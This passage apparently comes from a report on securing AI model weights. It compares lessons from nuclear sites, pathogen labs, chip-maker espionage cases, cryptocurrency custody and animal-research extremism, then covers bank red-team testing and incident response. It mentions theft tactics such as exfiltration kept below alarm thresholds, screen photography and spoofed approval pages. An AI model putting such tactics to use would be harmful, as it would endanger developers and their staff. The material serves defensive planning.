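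Some guards have also seen tests in advance. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had viewed computer simulations of a 2003 exercise before it took place. The inspector general's office began another inquiry there in August 2012, after an inspector noticed a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol vehicle. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that many of the security contractor's staff, including captains and ordinary officers, had received the test and its answers. The investigators found no proof of an intent to cheat, but doubted the witnesses who denied it.

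Mock attacks suit AI developers well, since testers can copy a harmless dummy file instead of real weights. The security team shouldn't know the date in advance, and the people who would be embarrassed by a failure shouldn't choose the testers.

Nuclear operators also keep reassessing employees in sensitive jobs, a practice known as personnel reliability. The NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* refers to the rules on criminal-history checks for anyone who may enter a plant without an escort. American plants also use psychological assessments, random drug and alcohol tests and repeated background checks, and they train supervisors to notice changes in behaviour. A plant can suspend a worker's access while it investigates a concern.

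There is little evidence of how many insider attacks background checks prevent, but they don't prevent all of them. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, which put the reactor out of action for months. Investigators suspected an insider but have never publicly identified one. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), a study of such cases by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, warns managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem.

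For an AI developer, regular reassessment makes sense for the few dozen people who can read the weights or approve access to them. Reassessing every researcher would drive people away for little benefit. Random drug tests seem particularly hard to justify, because an intoxicated AI researcher can't cause a reactor accident, and US disability law limits the medical examinations an employer can demand.

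### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 nuclear site stores most of the United States' highly enriched uranium and had a security budget of about $150 million for 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences, reached the uranium storage building and defaced it. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, from the Project On Government Oversight, says they sang and chanted there until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

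The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes what went wrong after the alarms sounded. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera, which the rules prohibited for this purpose, and missed the activists even though they were in the picture. The fixed camera covering that spot had been out of order for about six months. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance, because workmen often came at night unannounced. When an officer arrived, he stayed in his car to answer a phone call and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

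Many of these failures had become routine. False alarms were common, so guards had learned to ignore them. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out the combined effect of the faults. When a sensor failed, the site sent a guard to look instead, and this stopgap could become permanent. Technicians tested only whether a device was sending a signal, so nobody knew how long one important feature had been off. One company ran the cameras and alarms, and another employed the guards.

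Y-12 nevertheless had excellent ratings, and officials regarded it as one of the best sites in the country. The government's quarterly reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A review two months before the break-in had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

The activists never entered the building or touched any uranium, so the case doesn't prove that thieves could have stolen some. An armed gang might have met a faster response, though it would have had the same head start. Computer security can fail in a similar way. A developer's monitoring software can correctly flag a large data transfer, only for the analyst on duty to dismiss the alarm after closing 200 false ones that night. An annual security budget doesn't show whether staff respond to alarms, so developers should count how many each analyst handles, treat a dead log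 feed as an urgent fault, and measure the time from the first alarm to the moment someone cuts off the intruder.

### Pathogen laboratories

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Laboratories had worried mainly about accidents and outside thieves, but investigators came to suspect a scientist who was authorised to handle the spores.

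The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone. Ivins looked after RMR-1029, a flask of spores that contained the same unusual genetic variants as the spores in the letters. He had worked alone in his laboratory at night unusually often shortly before the mailings, and the FBI said he had given investigators a misleading sample. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

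There are doubts about both the scientific evidence and the case against Ivins. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the GAO criticised the FBI's genetic testing, partly because the FBI had not quantified the uncertainty in its results. At least a hundred other people had access to spores from the flask, and no witness or physical trace placed Ivins at the letterbox. The FBI had also pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before the government cleared him and paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Ivins remains a plausible culprit, but it would be wrong to base a security programme on the assumption that he did it.

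Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required the FBI to check anyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens. The checks cover serious criminal charges, illegal drug use and commitment to a mental institution, among other things. Ivins had no criminal record and kept his access under these rules until late 2007. An expert panel that read his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and that the Army had not followed up the information available to it. Since 2013, laboratories holding the most dangerous agents have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep reassessing it, and give colleagues a way to report concerns.

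Nobody has shown that suitability checks work. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended against a national personnel reliability programme in 2009, because they found too little evidence of its benefits to justify the burden. Dias and colleagues (2010), in a *PNAS* study of anthrax and Ebola research, estimated that each scientific paper cost two to five times as much to produce after new laws introduced wider security rules. Some of the increase may have had other causes, such as the surge in funding after 2001, which attracted newcomers to the field.

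In 2009 the Army institute also stopped most of its work to count its stocks, and found more than 9,000 vials that were not recorded in its database. Even a perfect count would not reveal that a scientist had taken a few cells and grown more at home. AI developers have the same problem with unrecorded copies of model weights.

AI developers can divide work as pathogen laboratories do. Much anthrax research uses a weakened strain that can't cause the normal disease, so only some scientists need the dangerous one. Similarly, AI researchers can often try an idea on a small model first, although some abilities appear only in the largest models. For suitability checks, a conversation with a manager who knows the employee well is probably more useful than a database search, provided the employee can admit to being ill without losing her career.

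### Chip makers

Chip makers fear that competitors and hostile states will obtain manufacturing methods that took years to develop. Their position is closer to an AI developer's, because the secrets are in files and in engineers' heads, and thousands of people need some of those secrets to do their jobs. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print circuits onto chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

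| Case | What happened | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at ASML and NXP | He shared chip-making files with a contact in Russia, 2023–24 | Three years in prison | Not public |
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron | A former engineer photographed secret files with colleagues' help, 2023–25 | 10 years for him; six, three and two for the TSMC staff | TSMC noticed abnormal access |
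| TSMC deputy manager | He allegedly copied 21 documents for a company in China, 2023–24 | Indicted; prosecutors want seven years | An internal investigation and a spying inquiry |
| Engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory-chip maker | He allegedly filmed company secrets to get a job in China | Indicted | Device locations compared with door and computer records |

A Rotterdam court convicted the ASML engineer, whom Dutch media call German A., in July 2025. He had sent files through Google Drive and Telegram, according to a law firm's summary, Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). Prosecutors also claimed that he had carried USB sticks to Moscow and received €40,000 in cash, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). The court acquitted him of taking the sticks. It also found no proof of payment and sentenced him to three years, one less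 than prosecutors wanted, according to AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025).

Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets* says the employee opened files beyond the scope of his job for several years. Monitoring should catch that kind of activity, but no public account says it did. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the Dutch intelligence service told prosecutors about his contact with a Russian intelligence officer, and that the service's message was dated after his arrest had become known. The court also rejected the argument that the files were out of date, because old technology can still help a country that is further behind. Last year's AI training methods can likewise help a country that is behind in AI.

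Chen Li-ming, who organised the Tokyo Electron scheme, had left TSMC for one of its equipment suppliers and wanted to win the supplier more orders. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* describes how three former colleagues helped him. In August 2023, one opened a secret file on a work laptop in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and let Chen photograph the screen. Another opened one remotely from his home. The third, who was sentenced to six years in prison, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent pictures of files on an even newer process.

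According to Taipei Times (2026), TSMC found irregularities in its own investigation and reported the case on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after the first photographs. TVBS News says the company's monitoring had flagged "abnormal access". Chen's sentence became final in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary must pay NT$150 million (nearly $5 million), two-thirds of it to TSMC. The court punished the subsidiary for failing to supervise Chen and did not find that managers had ordered the thefts. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the secrets had reached anyone else.

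The two indictments from 2026 remain allegations. In the TSMC manager's case, *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) says the company discovered the copying itself and recovered every document. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) traces the prosecution to an inquiry into a suspected Chinese military spy network. Both accounts could be true. Even if TSMC recovered every document, further copies could have been made first. In the Nanya case, no single record would have been enough. The evidence came from comparing the locations of the engineer's devices with the times he passed through doors and used his computer (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data*, 2026).

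Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the people who photographed screens. A developer can reduce this risk by allowing its most valuable documents to be opened only in certain rooms, and by banning phones there. It can also display each reader's name faintly across the page, so that a photograph shows whose screen it came from. Engineers who work from home would lose some convenience, but only for a small set of documents. The borrowed password would have been useless if logging in had also required a hardware security key.

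Chip makers also lose whole teams. Computable's *ASML opnieuw dupe van bedrijfsspionage* (2024) describes an earlier theft of source code from ASML's American subsidiary, in which an engineer moved to Beijing and about twenty colleagues followed him. Long prison sentences may deter some engineers. Taiwan toughened its law, but no count of thefts before and after the change shows how many engineers were deterred.

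### Cryptocurrency firms

Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can empty it within minutes, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Firms therefore often require multiple keys for a transfer, such as any two of three keys held by different people in different places. They also keep most of their money on devices without an internet connection.

The choice of numbers matters. Suppose that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being lost, and that these events are independent.

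| Keys needed | A thief gets enough keys | The owner loses too many to act |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring both of two keys gives the best protection against theft, because a thief has only two keyholders to attack and needs both keys. But it nearly doubles the owner's risk of being locked out compared with a single key. Adding a third key and requiring any two removes most of that risk. An AI developer that wants two people to approve each copy of its weights should name more than two possible approvers, or staff will resort to the emergency procedure when one is on holiday.

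Splitting control among several keyholders has failed when the keys weren't independent. In 2022 hackers stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a network behind an online game. Transfers needed five of nine keys, but one company held four, and the hackers got the fifth through an old permission that nobody had withdrawn. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had tampered with the web page the approvers used, so it showed them a harmless transaction while they were approving the theft. Two-person rules for model weights have the same flaw if both people rely on the same system to show them the request. The second approver should check it on a separate system.

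Some cryptocurrency firms also delay large withdrawals. Coinbase offered accounts that waited 48 hours before releasing money, during which the owner could cancel. This is one of the easiest practices for AI developers to copy, because research staff, unlike traders who need cash immediately, seldom need to move a full set of weights to a new site within the hour. Splitting the decryption key protects stored copies and backups of the weights, but it helps less than it does in cryptocurrency because a server that runs the model needs the weights decrypted all day.

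As stealing cryptocurrency keys has become harder, some criminals have attacked the keys' owners instead. On the night of 21 January 2025, a gang kidnapped David Balland and his partner from their home in central France. Balland co-founded Ledger, a French company that makes devices for keeping keys offline. According to Cryptoast's *Le dernier membre de l'organisation criminelle ayant enlevé David Balland*, the kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers, sent a video of it to another co-founder, and demanded €10 million. Police freed Balland the next day and found his partner soon afterwards. They arrested ten suspects within three days, and Spanish police caught the last fugitive in March 2026. Investigators suspect that a 26-year-old prisoner ordered the kidnapping from his cell.

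Cryptoast counts about twenty such cases in France since late 2025. The security firm CertiK, which sells services to the industry, counted 72 physical attacks worldwide in 2025, 75 per cent more than in 2024. Such lists rely on press reports and police statements, so part of the increase may come from greater attention. They also miss victims who paid quietly.

Split keys did not protect Balland, because the gang wanted someone else to pay for his release. Police and cryptocurrency firms could trace and freeze most of the ransom, but an AI developer could not do the same with weights handed to a kidnapper. It should decide in advance never to release weights as a ransom, agree with the police on how it would respond to a kidnapping, and guard the homes of people a gang might think rich.

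### Animal research

Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, feared for its staff's safety and its own survival. In 1997 a television documentary showed workers there hitting dogs. In 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company down.

Much of the campaign was lawful protest, but some of its supporters damaged cars, sent hoax bombs and told neighbours that employees were paedophiles. In February 2001 three masked men beat the managing director, Brian Cass, with pickaxe handles outside his home. One of them, David Blenkinsop, received a three-year sentence. Activists also published staff members' addresses and demonstrated outside their houses at night, so their families suffered too.

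SHAC did the most commercial damage by going after companies that Huntingdon depended on. A bank, an insurance broker or a cleaning firm usually had little to lose by dropping one customer, and many did so after a few threats or noisy visits. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its loan. By mid-2001 no commercial bank would serve Huntingdon, so the Bank of England had to give it an account, and the government later arranged insurance. In 2003 bombs exploded at two Californian companies that the bombers linked to Huntingdon. In September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed listing the shares of Huntingdon's parent company on the morning they were due to start trading.

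Britain built its response over several years. In 2003 the High Court granted Huntingdon an injunction that kept protesters away from employees' homes and limited demonstrations at its sites. Breaking it was a crime, so police could arrest someone for being in a prohibited area without proving a threat. A 2005 law made it an offence to harm an animal research company by threatening its suppliers. A national police unit connected incidents that local forces had treated as separate nuisances. In May 2007 about 700 officers raided addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium. In January 2009 a court sentenced seven SHAC organisers to between 4 and 11 years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail.

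Attacks fell steeply over these years, and SHAC closed in 2014 with Huntingdon still in business. The new law, the injunctions and the arrests overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But a small core group organised the violence, and attacks declined after the police arrested its members, which suggests that the arrests mattered a good deal. The injunctions probably gave families relief sooner. They also restricted peaceful protesters, and critics argued that companies were using a law against stalking to silence a political movement.

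In 2014, 72 British organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, promising to explain how and why they use animals. Many have since published photographs and let visitors into their laboratories. This may have made it easier for scientists to defend their work in public, but most of the fall in violence happened before 2014, so openness can't be the main cause. Openness is also unlikely to persuade someone who considers the work murder.

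The home of an AI developer's chief executive has already been attacked, and some critics of AI developers believe the work could kill everyone. Developers should ask their banks, insurers, landlords and data-centre builders now how they would respond to threats from activists, and line up replacements for any that would leave. They should also share reports of threats with each other and with one police unit. An injunction makes sense against particular people who harass staff at home, but a broad one against protest would give critics a fair complaint. Being open about safety tests and risks reveals no trade secrets and is worth doing anyway, but developers should not rely on it for protection.

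### Whether weights are too different

The main objection to these comparisons is that nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories guard physical objects under state regulation. A thief can copy model weights without taking anything away. AI research also depends on many people working closely with the models, so a developer that restricted access as tightly as a uranium store does would halt its own research.

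Model weights can be copied, unlike nuclear material, but chip designs and cryptocurrency keys are just as easy to copy, and pathogens multiply. Physical theft can also go unnoticed. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant in Podolsk, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The plant accepted a few per cent of its uranium as lost in processing, and he kept his thefts within that margin. Police caught him by accident while arresting his neighbours for stealing batteries. A hacker could use the same method to steal model weights by sending them out just below the alarm threshold.

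Because weights can be copied, a developer can't be sure of recovering them after they have left its network. Stolen nuclear material can be easier to recover. Police found Smirnov's uranium in his luggage, and nuclear sites train guards to chase thieves and take the material back. A developer has to focus on slowing the transfer and stopping it in time, because plans that begin after the theft are less useful.

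State regulation makes a bigger difference. The NRC receives secret intelligence about likely attackers, requires every plant to meet the same standard, and can shut down one that doesn't. An AI developer has to guess at the threat and pay for defences that its competitors may skip. But regulation doesn't guarantee good security. Y-12 belonged to the government and worked under detailed federal rules, yet it still didn't fix its broken cameras. The useful part of regulation is an inspector who doesn't depend on the site's own reports. A developer can hire one without waiting for a law, though it can also dismiss one whose findings it dislikes.

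The point about wide access is right for research knowledge but much weaker for model weights. The rise in the cost of pathogen research is a reason not to apply strict rules to a whole field. But most AI researchers can use a model without being able to copy it, just as most workers at a nuclear plant never handle its fuel. Strict controls on the few people who can copy weights would not affect most research.

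The objection therefore rules out running an AI company like a weapons plant, but not adopting practices that apply to only a few people, rooms or irreversible actions.

| Practice | Field | Does it transfer? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the attackers to defeat | Nuclear | Yes | An outsider should check that it is realistic |
| Mock attacks | Nuclear | Yes | Defenders must not know the date or the plan |
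| Urgent repair of broken sensors | Nuclear, after Y-12 | Yes | Includes logs and alarms that have stopped working |
| Repeated checks on staff | Nuclear, pathogens | In part | Only for people who can copy weights or approve copying; benefit unproven |
| Armed pursuit and recovery of stolen material | Nuclear | No | A stolen file may already have copies |
| Exact stock counts | Nuclear, pathogens | In part | Finds forgotten copies, but a thief leaves the original in place |
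| Harmless substitutes for most research | Pathogens | In part | Small models lack some abilities of large ones |
| Comparison of door, device and computer records | Chips | Yes | Needs limits on who can see staff records |
| Rooms without phones for secret documents | Chips | In part | Too disruptive for everyday research |
| Split control and delays | Cryptocurrency | Yes | Approvers need independent screens and deputies |
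| Key splitting for data in use | Cryptocurrency | No | A running model needs its weights decrypted |
| Injunctions against harassment at home | Animal research | In part | Useless against unknown or hired attackers |
| Backup banks, insurers and suppliers | Animal research | Yes | The developer must arrange them before a campaign starts |
| Openness about contested work | Animal research | In part | May win public support; no evidence that it stops violence |

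## Testing the defences and responding to an attack

A developer that has decided which attackers to stop still has to test whether it can stop them. Nuclear plants stage mock attacks, but banks are a closer model because most of the attacks they fear come over a network. Regulators in Britain and the European Union have detailed schemes for testing banks' defences.

### How banks test themselves

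Since 2014, the Bank of England and its fellow regulators have tested banks' defences through a scheme called CBEST. The European Central Bank publishes a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, which national authorities can adopt. In both, an outside intelligence firm works out who might attack a particular bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems without its security staff knowing.

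| | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenarios | An accredited outside firm, with comments from the regulator | An outside firm; the bank chooses at least three, with advice from the authority |
| What is in scope | Services the regulator picks, and the systems behind them | Critical functions the bank picks and the authority approves |
| Who knows | A small control group at the bank, the regulator and the outside firms | The same, with the authority in place of the regulator |
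| Length of the testing phase | About 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| What the authority sees | Findings without sensitive technical details, and a plan for repairs | Reports from testers and defenders, a summary and a plan for repairs |

The testers have to capture "flags", which are goals such as reading a protected file or taking control of a payment system. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on its internal network, and records that it did so. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), this makes the best use of the limited time for a test. Otherwise a strong outer defence could use up all 12 weeks, and nobody would learn how weak the systems behind it were.

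The control group includes people at the top of the bank's incident escalation chain, so it can stop a colleague from calling the police about a fake attack. It can also halt the test. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers tell the group in advance, as far as possible, which internet addresses and tools they will use, so that the group can recognise a real attack that happens at the same time.

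Afterwards the testers report what they did, the defenders report what they noticed, and the two teams then go through the attack together. A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail grade, but the authority signs a statement that the bank followed the rules, and can refuse to sign. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* lists ways a bank might cheat, such as leaving out weak systems, tipping off security staff, altering the report or pressing the testers for a good result. Testers who suspect cheating must tell the regulator.

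The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which testers used 469 successful tactics. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, helpdesks did not check who was calling, and poorly tuned monitoring missed data leaving the network. The report doesn't give the number of tactics that failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't compare tested banks with untested ones, so it can't show how much the tests reduce real break-ins. Still, regulators have checked these firms' security for years, and AI developers have little reason to assume they would do better.

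### A test for an AI developer

An AI developer could ask testers to imitate a gang with $1 million that has bribed an engineer. CBEST requires testers to consider malicious insiders, including one who is "part of a sponsored attack", and suggests using real staff profiles and devices. The developer can give the testers an engineer's laptop and account to find out what a bribed engineer could do.

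Suitable goals for the testers would be to copy out a dummy file as large as the real weights, read a fake research memo, or get a second approver to accept a false request. The developer should start at least one attempt on a weekend. It also has to protect its training runs during the tests, because an accidental shutdown could waste weeks of computing.

No regulator runs such tests for AI developers, so someone who reports directly to the board should choose the testers and approve the scope. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for top-level security tests second among the field's most cost-effective tasks, which suggests that AI developers still lack an agreed standard. The testers will learn how to steal the weights, and a sponsor could try to bribe them too, so their contract should require them to follow security rules at least as strict as the developer's own, as the ECB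 recommends for banks.

### Entering buildings and approaching staff

TIBER-EU testers may break into a building to reach the network or plant a device, provided the bank formally consents and they stay within the law. Everyone with authority over the building has to consent. In 2019 two testers from the security company Coalfire entered a county courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county sheriff's office arrested them for burglary, and prosecutors took months to drop the case.

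A developer that rents its offices needs the landlord's written permission for the test. The testers should carry a letter with two telephone numbers that someone will answer at night. If the guards are armed, a supervisor who knows about the test should be nearby, because a guard might mistake a tester for a real intruder and shoot. Testers should never try to enter an employee's home or approach an employee's family.

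Staged approaches to staff need stricter limits. The ECB says contracts should forbid testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. A fake threat frightens people as much as a real one, and an offer of money might tempt someone whom no criminal would have approached. In 2020 the internet company GoDaddy tested its staff with an email promising a fake Christmas bonus, and later apologised.

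In a fairer test, someone posing as a recruiter asks about the employee's current work, without mentioning money, and ends the conversation once the employee has agreed or refused to talk. The company should tell all staff that it runs such tests, explain each one soon afterwards, and give managers only totals. Lawyers should check the script first. California, for example, generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and testers can't pose as police officers.

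The test should measure how many people report the approach. If testers contact 20 randomly chosen employees and 12 report it, the rate is 60 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. Staff may also dismiss a real recruiter as another test, so the company should thank them for every report in the same way.

### What a board or auditor should ask to see

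OpenAI has described access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. These measures are sensible, but a list doesn't show whether they work together or whether anyone responds to an alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety and security claims, and that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supplies.

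| What the developer says | What that leaves open | Result to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any copy of the weights | Whether the second one checks | Share of false requests that approvers refused |
| A cap limits outgoing data | Whether some route avoids it | How much of a dummy file the testers got out, and how |
| A team watches for intruders day and night | Whether it acts on alarms | Time from the testers' first step to the alarm, and from the alarm to cutting them off |
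| Staff know how to report a recruiter | Whether they do | Share of staged approaches that staff reported, and how soon |
| Engineers have fixed the faults | Whether the fixes work | Outcome when testers tried again |

The board needs the full report and should also ask who chose the testers, who knew about the test, what was out of scope and what help the testers received. A version without technical details is often enough for a regulator or auditor, provided they can ask for more. The public could at least learn the date, the testers' name and the class of attacker the test covered.

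One good test result is only modest evidence that a developer's defences work. If attackers as skilled as the testers would succeed one time in three, the developer would still pass two tests in three. A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" that should add to a firm's own testing. A developer that rebuilds its systems every few months needs smaller tests between TIBER-EU tests, which normally take place every three years.

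### When an employee reports an offer of money

Before any incident, the developer should put one person in charge of emergencies, with a deputy. Both need the authority to cut off a server or hire guards in the middle of the night.

In the first hour, the person in charge thanks the employee, writes down her account and saves the original messages, which may contain technical details that screenshots lose. The employee shouldn't reply to the recruiter, delete anything or tell colleagues. If the recruiter expects an answer or a meeting soon, the company calls the police at once, because they may want to watch the meeting, as the FBI did in the Tesla case. If he has threatened her or mentioned her home, her safety comes first.

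During the first day, the security team searches email and visitor records for the recruiter's number, address and cover story, to find out who else he has approached. It warns the employee's colleagues about the story without naming her. It also checks for unusual downloads by her colleagues, since one of them may already have accepted his offer. If she has given him a password or a document, the security team changes the password and works out what he could do with the document.

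Over the next few weeks, the company keeps in touch with her in case the recruiter comes back. It passes his details to other developers, unless the police ask it to wait. His questions may also show what the sponsor wants. If he asked only about one project, the company should tighten access to that project and ask former members of its team whether they have heard from him.

### When weights or research may have been copied

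The team must first decide whether to stop the intruder or watch him. If he may be stealing model weights, the team should cut the connection immediately. If he has reached only less valuable files, watching him for a few hours may reveal his other ways in, but the team has to be sure it can stop him from going further.

Within the first hour, engineers disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them on, because evidence in memory is lost when the power goes off. They discuss the incident by phone or on a separate system, because the intruder may be reading the company's messages. If the suspect is an employee, the company suspends his access and secures his devices before anyone questions him, which Google did not do with Linwei Ding.

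On the first day, the team copies the logs to a place the intruder can't reach and asks hosting companies and suppliers to save theirs, since many systems delete logs automatically. It replaces passwords, keys and login tokens, and looks for any access the intruder has set up. The company calls the police, tells the board and has lawyers check its deadlines for reporting the breach.

The team also has to estimate what he took. If 150 gigabytes left the network, they could include a full copy of a 2-terabyte model, because the model would take up only 144 gigabytes if compressed 13.9 times, as in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. The team can rule out a full copy only if it knows what the data was or if the amount was smaller than a compressed copy.

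In the following weeks, outside investigators should check the team's conclusions. Partners need to hear quickly if their data or systems are at risk, even if the investigation isn't finished. A public statement should separate what the company has confirmed from what it doesn't know. "We have no evidence that weights were taken" is misleading if the relevant logs are missing. The police may ask the company to delay an announcement while they pursue a suspect, but people in danger need a warning straight away.

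### What can still be done once weights are gone

RAND says it is important to plan for the harm that could follow a theft of model weights, but its 2024 study did not cover this, so developers have less guidance on it than on preventing theft.

If the thief has only an encrypted copy of the model and hasn't stolen the key, the developer can destroy or replace the key. If the thief has a usable copy, he still needs computing power to run it. The developer can give cloud companies and file-sharing sites the digital fingerprints of the stolen files and ask them to remove matches. A small change to a file defeats a simple fingerprint, and a thief with his own machines can avoid these companies. Removing public copies may still keep the model from less capable criminals for a while.

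The developer should also warn the people the model could harm. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find them first and tell the software's makers. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should tell governments and the companies that sell made-to-order DNA. A developer can prepare by listing each powerful model's most dangerous abilities and whom to call about them.

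A court can order a known thief or buyer to stop using stolen research. If a competitor may have received it unknowingly, the developer's lawyer can write to say that it was stolen, which makes it harder for the competitor to claim ignorance later. The letter should describe the secret in no more detail than necessary.

### When someone threatens a researcher

In the first hour after a researcher receives a threatening message, the company finds out where she and her family are and gets them somewhere safe. It calls their local police, who may be far from its offices. She keeps the message and doesn't answer it. Her colleagues shouldn't discuss the threat online, because the attacker could learn from their posts where she has gone.

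A threat assessor should make an initial judgement of the danger by the end of the first day. The company puts guards at the threatened employee's home or pays for her to stay elsewhere, and with her agreement tells her children's school whom to look out for. It suspends her power to approve copies of the weights without reducing her pay or status. It should also warn other offices and anyone else the message names.

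In the first weeks, the company and the police review the danger on fixed dates, so that protection doesn't end merely because nothing has happened. Protection should continue even after the police arrest a hired attacker. In California, an employer can ask a court to order someone who has made a credible threat of violence to stay away from an employee, though such an order is little use against a hired attacker. The researcher should have a say in decisions about her protection and someone to talk to who doesn't report to her manager.

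### Whether to pay

Refusing to pay, as Coinbase did, is usually the right choice when criminals threaten to publish stolen data, because they may keep the data even if they are paid. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, it found data from victims who had paid.

Suppose publication would cost a developer $100 million and the gang demands $20 million. If paying cut the chance of publication from 60 to 45 per cent, the developer would pay $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $15 million. If paying cut the chance to 10 per cent, it would avoid an expected loss of $50 million and look worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the value of paying depends on whether criminals keep their word. They also leave out the likelihood that a company known to pay will attract more demands.

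Paying a ransom for stolen weights is an especially bad idea, because a hired gang may already have given a copy to its sponsor. Paying can also be illegal. The US Treasury can fine a company for paying a sanctioned group, even if the company didn't know who was behind the demand.

A kidnapping is different, since a life is at stake and the family may want to pay regardless of what the company thinks. The police and an experienced negotiator should advise both the family and the company, and the company should still refuse to hand over weights. In either kind of case, the company can refuse and still keep talking to the criminals through a negotiator, who can ask for proof and gain time for the police to trace them.

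### Looking for the sponsor

The information an intruder looked for may be the best early clue to who sponsored the attack. A gang working for itself would probably take customer data it could sell. An intruder who ignores that data and reads everything about one training method may have a client, though he might also hope to find a buyer later. Payments, repeated cover stories and the wording of instructions can connect one attack to another.

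Courts can help the company find out who was behind an attack, though it can't search a private investigator's office itself. In the United States, it can sue unknown defendants and ask the court for permission to demand account records from internet companies. English courts can order someone who was innocently mixed up in wrongdoing, such as a bank, to disclose who was responsible. These methods are slow, and they often fail if the records are abroad or the accounts used false names.

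The developer should keep its suspicions out of public statements. A hired attacker might plant traces that point to a competitor, and a false accusation could lead to a lawsuit while the real sponsor destroys the evidence.

### Warnings between developers and help from governments

A recruiter who fails at one developer may try another the next day. The first developer should warn the others within hours, because the recruiter can easily change his phone number. A useful warning includes his aliases, phone numbers, payment addresses and cover story, but leaves out the name of the employee he approached.

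However, one of the recipients might be the sponsor. A neutral body can pass on warnings without saying which company or project the recruiter was targeting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. *AI Security Priorities* still ranks better sharing of information about incidents and threats second among the field's most important tasks, and shared plans for responding to incidents third among the most cost-effective.

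In the United States, the FBI investigates hacking, economic espionage and many threats. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes warnings and offers some organisations free scans for weaknesses. Intelligence agencies that learn of a plan to kill or kidnap someone generally have to warn that person. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates unreleased models, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says every major American developer takes part voluntarily. But testing a model doesn't show whether a gang could steal it or reach the people who made it.

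Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helps victims of serious computer attacks. It also runs a free Early Warning Service that tells organisations about threats to their networks, using some sources unavailable elsewhere, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, publishes advice on guarding buildings and vetting staff. The National Crime Agency investigates organised crime, and local police warn people who face a real and immediate threat to their lives.

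Neither government routinely guards private researchers, and both can act only on what they know. A developer should register for these services, but it still has to pay for its own guards, investigators and round-the-clock security team.
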